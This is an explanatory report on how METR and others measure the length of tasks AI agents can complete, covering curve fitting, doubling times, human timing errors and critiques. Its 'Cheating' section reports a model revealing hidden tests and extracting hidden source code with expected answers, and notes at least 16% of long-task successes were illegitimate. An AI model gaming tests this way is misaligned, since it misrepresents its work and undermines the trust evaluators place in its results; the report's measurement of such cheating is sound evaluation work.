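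The results depend strongly on program size. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs such as a calendar utility (Clark, 2026). By June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But every model failed on the most complex programs (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*), which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer months. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

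Epoch AI published Opus 4.7's failures as well as its successes, which shows where the model's ability runs out. From the successes alone, readers could not have ruled out a success rate as low as 5%. Publishing the failures also makes it possible to estimate the uncertainty in the score, which can't be done for Bun or the browser. If each of the 25 programs counts as one independent observation, the standard error on a score of 56% is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25), or about 10 percentage points.

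Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. Each model rebuilds every program in two programming languages, which makes 30 tasks. It attempts each task three times, and all 90 attempts count toward the score. Repeated attempts help separate luck from ability. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks would succeed on all three attempts at half of them, while a model with a 50% chance on every task would do so on about one in eight.

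MirrorCode comes closer to answering the easy question than any of the four projects, because Epoch AI chose the programs in advance and counts every attempt. It still falls short because some of the 25 programs would take a person much less than 80 hours, and the success rate on the longer ones is probably below the overall 56%. Every target is also a command-line program with an exact correct output, so a high score would be little evidence that an agent could do research, or even design a new application.

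### Greenblatt's argument from checkable tasks

Large demonstrations have already changed some forecasts. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raised his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He defines full automation as the point at which firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%.

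Greenblatt's argument concerns software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He estimated that public models in a good harness already had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. He had expected the horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put the ratio at around 20.

Greenblatt thinks checkability helps in two ways. Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can grade, and an agent can write its own tests and improve its work until it passes them. An agent that makes poor decisions can still finish, because it finds out about most of its mistakes, but it will not finish dependably. Greenblatt expected the horizon at a 90% success rate to be only hours or days.

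Greenblatt also ran his own experiments, in which agents attempted two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to continue. On a difficult AI research task, a similar setup made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because the agents were bad at finding and choosing ideas. He doesn't name the tasks, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

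His increase from 15% to 28% raises the odds from 3:17 to 7:18, or by a factor of about 2.2. So he treated the new evidence as roughly twice as likely if full automation arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. That is a moderate change for such impressive results, and the demonstrations account for only part of it. He also cites strong benchmark scores and an expected increase in training compute.

Greenblatt's evidence for changing his forecast includes Carlini's compiler and then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI on rebuilding software. A forecaster who counts the compiler, MirrorCode and Greenblatt's changed forecast as three independent reasons to expect faster progress would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

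A commenter on the Alignment Forum proposed that the successes owe more to how easily the largest tasks can be split up and delegated than to how well developers can train on them. If so, agents would do worse on work that can be checked but can't be divided among a large team of newcomers. Cotra suggests that it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people who can't see the whole to work on it.

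The evidence from these runs is mixed. Linux was easy to check, since it either ran or didn't, yet Carlini's agents stalled until he found a way to divide the work, which supports the commenter. But a single agent rebuilt gotree almost perfectly, which suggests that an agent with quick tests can make a lot of progress even when nobody divides the work. A useful experiment would give agents 80-hour tasks with good tests but no natural division into parts, and report every attempt.

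## How the length of tasks agents can do is measured

METR measures task length because agents often have the skills for every step of a job but struggle to string many steps together, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* explains. METR estimates a time horizon for each model from about a thousand runs, including failed ones, on tasks of known length, then fits a trend to the horizons of the leading models.

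### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks, which came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering tasks of eight hours each. The remaining 66 were new tasks that take a person at most 30 seconds, included so that METR could also measure models from before 2023.

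The shortest tasks need a single decision, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, the agent has to achieve a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies while keeping all its features.

A computer scores every task. Some tasks are marked only right or wrong. Others get a numerical score, and METR sets the passing mark at the level of human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the passing mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

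To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR uses only the successful attempts, because a failed one doesn't show how long the task takes to finish. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR set aside almost half. But if someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the task is probably long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that taking failed attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

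METR averages the times of successful human attempts with the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. Four hours is twice the faster time and half the slower one, which suits measuring progress in doublings.

Some tasks have no usable human completion time, often because nobody finished or attempted them. For 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the length themselves. METR also sometimes uses times from its quality checks of the tasks.

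### Running the agents

METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for the new model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. In the 2025 paper, it ran agents about eight times per task.

Afterwards, software and staff look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones. They also check that the model had enough tokens. The runs could finish in about a day, but crashes and repairs usually stretch the process to a week or two. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model, and its list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 after an update in May 2026.

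The software around the model can affect the result. In January 2026 METR replaced Vivaria, its system for running tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks in both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, and METR thinks the old harness and its prompts suited that model better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, but the difference in its scores was small enough to be due to chance.

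### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for each task and a record of successes and failures for each model. It fits a curve that relates the two. If t is the length of a task and p is the probability that a run succeeds, the curve is:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, log₂(t) goes up by one each time the task length doubles, so β measures how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. A larger α means better chances at every length. METR fits α and β by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

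At p = 0.5 the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − log 4)/β). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the 50% horizon h in place of α, where α = β·log₂(h).

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 runs at each of three task lengths. It succeeds 80 times on one-hour tasks, 50 times on four-hour tasks and 20 times on sixteen-hour tasks.

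| Task length | log₂(t) | Odds of success | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |

The logarithm of the odds of success falls by 1.39 every time the task length doubles twice, so β is about 0.69. At one hour, log₂(t) is zero, so α equals the logarithm of the odds at that length, which is 1.39. The 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/0.69), or 4 hours, and the 80% horizon is 1 hour. With this value of β, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

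Real results fit the curve only roughly. In the 2025 paper, task length was strongly related to average success rates, explaining about 80% of the variation. But success rates dropped abruptly between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, which the smooth curve doesn't capture. The formula also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

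### What a horizon of 40 hours means

A 50% time horizon of 40 hours means that the fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of completing, in one run, a task like those in METR's set that would take a skilled newcomer 40 hours. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a computer can score them.

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 40 hours, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work unattended for that long. Agents usually need much less time, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon may never have run for 40 hours. They are faster partly because, as METR explains, they often write code in one go and have to look up fewer things.

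A model can also fail tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and complete longer ones. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. The table gives the curve's predicted success rates at other task lengths.

| Task length | Success rate if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success rate if it is a sixth |
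|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80% | 75% |
| 20 hours | 67% | 63% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 33% | 37% |
| 160 hours | 20% | 25% |

An agent like this would complete roughly a third of 80-hour tasks, short of the half that the easy question requires. The strict question requires 80% success on tasks of that length, and at these ratios a model would need a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours to achieve it, even on tasks like METR's.

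The strict question also uses the time of someone who already knows the project, which can be much shorter than a newcomer's. When Kwa and colleagues timed a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer about 2 to 8 hours. The experiment was small, and the ratio may be lower for long projects because a newcomer has time to learn.

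### Related tasks and the margin of error

METR groups closely related tasks into families. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do many of the others, so sixteen successes in one family are weaker evidence than sixteen successes on unrelated tasks. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of sixteen has a weight of 1/4, so the family has a total weight of 4. A task unrelated to any other has a weight of 1. Large families still count for more than small ones, but much less than they would if every task had the same weight.

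METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap, which means refitting the curve to many artificial data sets made from the real one. For each data set, METR draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks from each chosen family and runs from each chosen task in the same way. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions. It indicates how much a horizon might differ if METR had used other tasks of the same general kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, and ErnestScribbler finds that adding that uncertainty makes the intervals 14% wider.

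These intervals become very wide when a model solves nearly every task, because METR needs plenty of failures to find the length at which success falls to 50%. In the January 2026 version of METR's measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. For the next model, Opus 4.6, Cotra estimates about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, a gap of about three and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

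Fitting choices also matter more when there are few informative tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme when data are scarce. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### From horizons to a doubling time

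To estimate the trend, METR plots each leading model's horizon against the model's announcement date, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose three models announced six months apart have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. Their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1 and 2, so the line rises by one every six months, which means the doubling time is six months.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any one model. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, so the doubling time would barely change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

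Forecasters need an accurate measure of the time horizon as well as its growth rate. If every horizon is measured at twice its true length, a forecast with the correct growth rate will be early by one doubling time.

### The first results

Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or almost seven months, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. Because o3 was well above the trend line, they suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. The 80% horizon had nearly the same doubling time, 204 days.

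Researchers read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by the newer o1 to see what had improved. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did this in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, possibly because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

The doubling time depended strongly on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to well-known open-source programs, horizons doubled in about 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 was 143 days. The paper suggests that the human times for SWE-bench may explain part of the difference, because they are estimates for people who know the code well. These estimates may be especially low for the easy tasks, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerate later growth.

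### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily game them. The number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

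METR then retested 14 models, and its estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend since 2023 steeper. The table compares the doubling times before and after the change. For the trend since 2019, METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023.

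| Period | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 days with the new ones. Both figures cover the same period and mostly the same models, so the drop doesn't mean that progress sped up. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It prefers the new set, but the old estimate is only just outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

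The starting date affects the doubling time even more. With the same tasks, it is 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024. The shorter period may be a better guide to the current pace, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual model can change the result more.

These revisions also make it risky to combine figures from different versions. A forecaster who compared GPT-5's old horizon with a newer model's Time Horizon 1.1 result would count part of the revision as progress. News reports can add to the confusion, as when Newsroom America described the original plot as showing a doubling every four months instead of seven. Four months is close to the 131-day doubling time that Time Horizon 1.1 gives for the period since 2023.

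### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR needed longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original ones took contractors eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results that include a new generation of tasks, TH2, some far longer than any in the earlier sets. They also added open-ended work that METR staff judged by hand.

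Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. If people succeed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, METR would need about six attempts to get three successful times for an 80-hour task. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the six attempts would take around 470 hours, or nearly twelve weeks of paid work for one task. Experts therefore estimate the lengths of the longest new tasks. If they overestimate by a factor of two, a measured horizon of 40 hours is really about 20.

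Faisal reports that the update put the time horizons of the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, and their doubling time at roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is between the January figures of 131 days for growth since 2023 and 89 days for growth since 2024. It suggests that rapid growth continued through 2026, but not that it sped up.

The horizons themselves lead to a similar result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours in Time Horizon 1.1. Going from 5.3 to 40 hours in a year takes nearly three doublings of about four months each. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

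The update includes a METR Capability Index (MCI) alongside the time horizon. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores models on a common scale that isn't measured in hours of human work. Such indices are often built with item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, even if nobody knows how long it would take a person.

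An index built this way can include tasks that are too long or too expensive to time, and errors in human completion times don't affect it. But its scores have no everyday meaning. To turn a score into a forecast about 80-hour tasks, a forecaster would still need to compare it with some tasks of known length.

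## Errors and limits in the measurement

If every measured horizon is wrong by the same factor k, the forecast date shifts by a fixed amount, log₂(k) doubling times. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold error shifts the date by about a year. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further ahead the forecast reaches.

### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30. Suppose an agent's true success rate on tasks of that length is 40%. With five independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5), or 22 percentage points, so the agent could easily succeed on one of the five, or on three. Running it several times on each task helps less than it would if the runs were independent. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that an AI model's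 repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's type of curve would predict about 60% for independent runs.

Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, is the clearest example. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have changed the model's estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. (METR later lowered the estimate to 12 hours when it corrected its regularization mistake.) The gap between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, so a single task could make a difference equal to almost five months of progress.

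The same problem affected estimates for the best models of 2025, at shorter task lengths. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous shash42 counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most that year. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar work and lengthen the model's horizon, perhaps without intending to.

METR has checked whether its public tasks distort the results. In a March note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons without those tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it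 hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR (2026) added them in Time Horizon 1.1, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But adding much longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

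### The shape of the curve

When long tasks are scarce, results on very short tasks can change the horizon. Barry edited the results for Opus 4.6, changing every failure on a task of under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a better record should mean a longer horizon.

Logistic regression gives great weight to unexpected results. Each failure adds a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability of failure that the curve predicted. If the curve predicted 99.9% success, the penalty is −ln(0.001), or 6.9. If it predicted 60%, the penalty is only 0.9. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks therefore influence the fit as much as many ordinary failures, and they make the curve flatter. A flatter curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, where few results constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

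Barry tried several reasonable alternatives to METR's curve. They lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same slope for every model, which suggests that METR adds noise by estimating a separate slope for each one.

The 80% horizon is especially uncertain, which matters for the strict question. Barry's alternatives make it up to twice as long, while Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures are about ten times too long. Moss says that METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so to succeed on 80% of them, an agent also has to manage many of the harder ones. The two analyses together allow a range of about twentyfold, or nearly 16 months of progress. METR acknowledges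 that its curve has too few parameters to estimate the 50% and 80% horizons independently. An agent that improves only on very hard tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's human workers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the human and AI reliability curves slope in the same direction, and a small improvement in the AI moves their crossing point a long way. But METR's workers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so the human curve is probably too low. The 1.9-month figure is therefore weak evidence that AI is progressing faster than METR reports.

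### Cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, its trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's horizon.

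| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 16 months of progress. Excluding the cheating runs gave such a wide interval because it left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

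For both the easy and the strict question, a run counts as a failure if the agent cheats, because it hasn't done the work. But the lowest figure may understate the model's skill, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. If OpenAI trained the next model not to cheat, its measured horizon could jump even if it were no better at programming.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the conclusion partly relies on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as new evidence that the trend has continued.

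Other models cheat too. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of over eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent appeared to succeed on half of its 40-hour tasks in unreviewed runs, and 16% of those successes were illegitimate, its real success rate would be 42%. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, as in the worked example for METR's curve, its real 50% horizon would be 29 hours.

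An error of that size equals less than two months of progress, so a constant rate of cheating would do little harm, but a changing rate could distort the trend. If newer models cheat more and reviewers miss it, horizons will seem to grow faster than they really do. If reviewers catch it and count every case as a failure, the models' skill will seem to grow more slowly than it really does.

### Human times

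In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, or a little over four months of progress, but they barely changed the doubling time.

The growth rate is so stable because METR fits its trend line to the logarithms of the horizons. If every human time is too long by a factor of c, a true horizon h becomes c·h, and

log₂(c·h) = log₂(c) + log₂(h)

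Every point on the chart moves up by log₂(c), so the line is higher but no steeper.

The line becomes steeper if the error grows with task length, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it does. METR recruited its workers mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task. Witkin thinks this rewarded most people for working slowly. Some of them also worked outside their specialty. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes a few seconds, but might finish a long one several times faster. If so, METR overestimated the length of its long tasks by a larger factor than that of its short ones, and the true horizons have grown more slowly than it measured.

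A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If METR's times are right for short tasks but five times too long for 12-hour ones, the true horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 2.4 hours, and the doubling time would be 6.8 months. A factor of five is the smallest gap METR found between its contractors and its own maintainers.

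Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, answered this kind of criticism in METR's January note on the limits of time horizons. Kwa argues that because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. This is a better defense of the trend since 2019 than of recent growth. Starting from GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, the same fivefold error would lengthen the doubling time only from 5.8 to 7 months. Kwa also accepts the economist Tom Cunningham's point that most of the longer tasks have estimated times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if those estimates are consistently too high or too low.

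Random errors in task times can also make recent horizons too long. METR's Barry found that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the time people later took to do the tasks. With errors this large, the longest listed times will include many overestimates. These tasks are easier for agents than their listed lengths suggest, so the strongest models get credit for longer tasks than they actually completed.

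To estimate this effect, Barry added more random error to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The correction reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but hardly changed the 50% horizons of models from before Opus 4.5. In the rough calculation from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, it lengthens the doubling time by about 10%. Barry considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

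ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger workers. If so, the listed times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easier ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. Testing this requires data on who attempted each task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide it.

### Whether each doubling is the same step

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's formula with a function f, whose shape they estimated from the results:

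log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

Here f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can level off but never decrease. The AI models share f and β, but each has its own ability α.

Their second version uses item response theory. Each task's difficulty is the value of f for its length, plus one random amount shared by its task family and another specific to the task. The model can therefore represent a short task that is unusually hard. It also accounts for the fact that repeated runs on a task tend to have the same result.

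To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four groups and used it to predict results on the fifth. Both new versions predicted better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures.

The fitted f rises almost steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. An AI model therefore had to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Witkin notes that in METR's recordings of its human workers, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in human time on such tasks may therefore have little to do with difficulty, which may partly explain why f is flat there.

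For the strongest models, all three curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch hardly changes their horizons. It matters more for forecasting, because none of these 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, between one week of work and several.

Suppose AI ability keeps improving at the rate that now doubles horizons every 3.6 months. The best models will go from 40-hour to 80-hour horizons in 1.8 months if difficulty rises half as fast over that range as it did before, and in 7.2 months if it rises twice as fast. A forecaster can't tell which is right from tasks under 30 hours, however well the curve fits them. The longer tasks in METR's November update could help, but if the experts' estimates of their lengths are wrong by a factor that changes with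 length, those errors could create a false flat stretch or hide a real one.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI model's ability, α, directly. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a more reliable measure of ability on its tasks than of time horizons in hours.

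Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale with equal steps also applies to time horizons. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. If each hour represented the same amount of capability, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the logarithmic scale more natural because the time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as problems get harder. By that argument, exponential growth in horizons may reflect fairly steady improvement in the models.

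A forecast about 80-hour tasks depends on the line on the logarithmic chart staying straight, whether or not each doubling is an equal gain in intelligence. But Lewis also suggests that the way METR assembled its tasks may have bent the line. The tasks of 30 seconds or less come from a different collection than most of the others. If success on the longer tasks depends more sharply on ability, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from one collection to the other, which they did at about the time of the apparent acceleration in 2024. If so, this would undermine forecasts that treat the faster growth since 2024 as a sign that AI development has sped up.

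### The choice of tasks

Even a larger set of perfectly timed tasks would be a poor guide to work that it doesn't resemble. Witkin's critique begins with the differences between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs, and METR had listed most of these differences itself. In METR's tasks, agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it.

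In its original paper, METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. The 30% figure is out of date because the models in that paper date from early 2025 or before, but the gap between tidy and messy work may remain. A multi-week project is likely to be messier than a one-hour task, because other people have more time to change their minds and early mistakes have more time to cause damage.

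Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers in training. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify in HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Barry compared horizons with and without published tasks and found that most hardly changed, which is some reassurance. But Barry removed only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks now in use, fewer than Witkin considers at risk.

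Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart can't be saved and that forecasters should look elsewhere. The same flawed tasks still separate weak models from strong ones very consistently, and a forecaster can learn something from that about other software tasks with clear tests. The criticisms are much stronger against claims about jobs in general.

Kwa concedes many of the same limits, including that METR's tasks leave out the collaboration that most months-long projects require. To avoid exaggerating what agents can do in ordinary work, METR would also need tasks more realistic than the ones developers use for training, and such tasks are difficult to build.

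Kwa still stands by the long-run growth rate of one doubling every six or seven months, and by the forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Kwa doesn't defend the exact horizon of any particular model. So far the forecast looks too cautious, because horizons on METR's tasks have grown faster than the long-run rate since 2023.

Measured horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Kwa reports that a METR follow-up found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost four years at seven months. Growth rates also differ, even within software. In the original paper, the horizon for open-source repairs doubled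 every 70 days.

Supporters of the trend point out that horizons have grown exponentially in several fields, which would be surprising if METR's result came only from its choice of tasks. Witkin replies in Transformer that the other benchmarks have many of the same faults. The human completion times are often guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard to do well on all of them. Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it still makes it unlikely that a quirk of METR's task set explains the whole trend.

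A time horizon has no useful meaning for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed: METR's test of video understanding, and a broad set of economically relevant tasks that Matthias Mertens and colleagues studied in 2026.

When an agent's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, β in METR's formula is close to zero, and the 50% horizon, 2^(α/β), becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in either parameter. With lengths measured in hours, suppose β is 0.05 and α is 0.2. The agent succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks and has a horizon of 16 hours. If α rises to 0.3, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises only to 57%, but its horizon rises to 64 hours. A company could honestly report that its agent's horizon had quadrupled even though users would barely notice a difference.

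METR's November update is a first step toward measuring less clearly defined work. Newsroom America reports *MIT Technology Review*'s view that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is hard to define. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new open-ended tests but said much more work was needed.

### Which conclusions survive

- Exponential growth in horizons since 2019, on software tasks with clear tests, survives all of the errors in human times that anyone has measured. An error that grows with task length would slow the growth without making it disappear.
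- The faster growth since 2023 or 2024 is less secure. It survives a constant error in human times, but overestimated long tasks, changing rates of cheating or a mismatch between METR's task collections could each account for part of it.
- The current horizon of about 40 hours is a rough figure. An error in human times of the size ErnestScribbler considered would put it anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, although that moves a forecast by only about four months in either direction at the recent pace.
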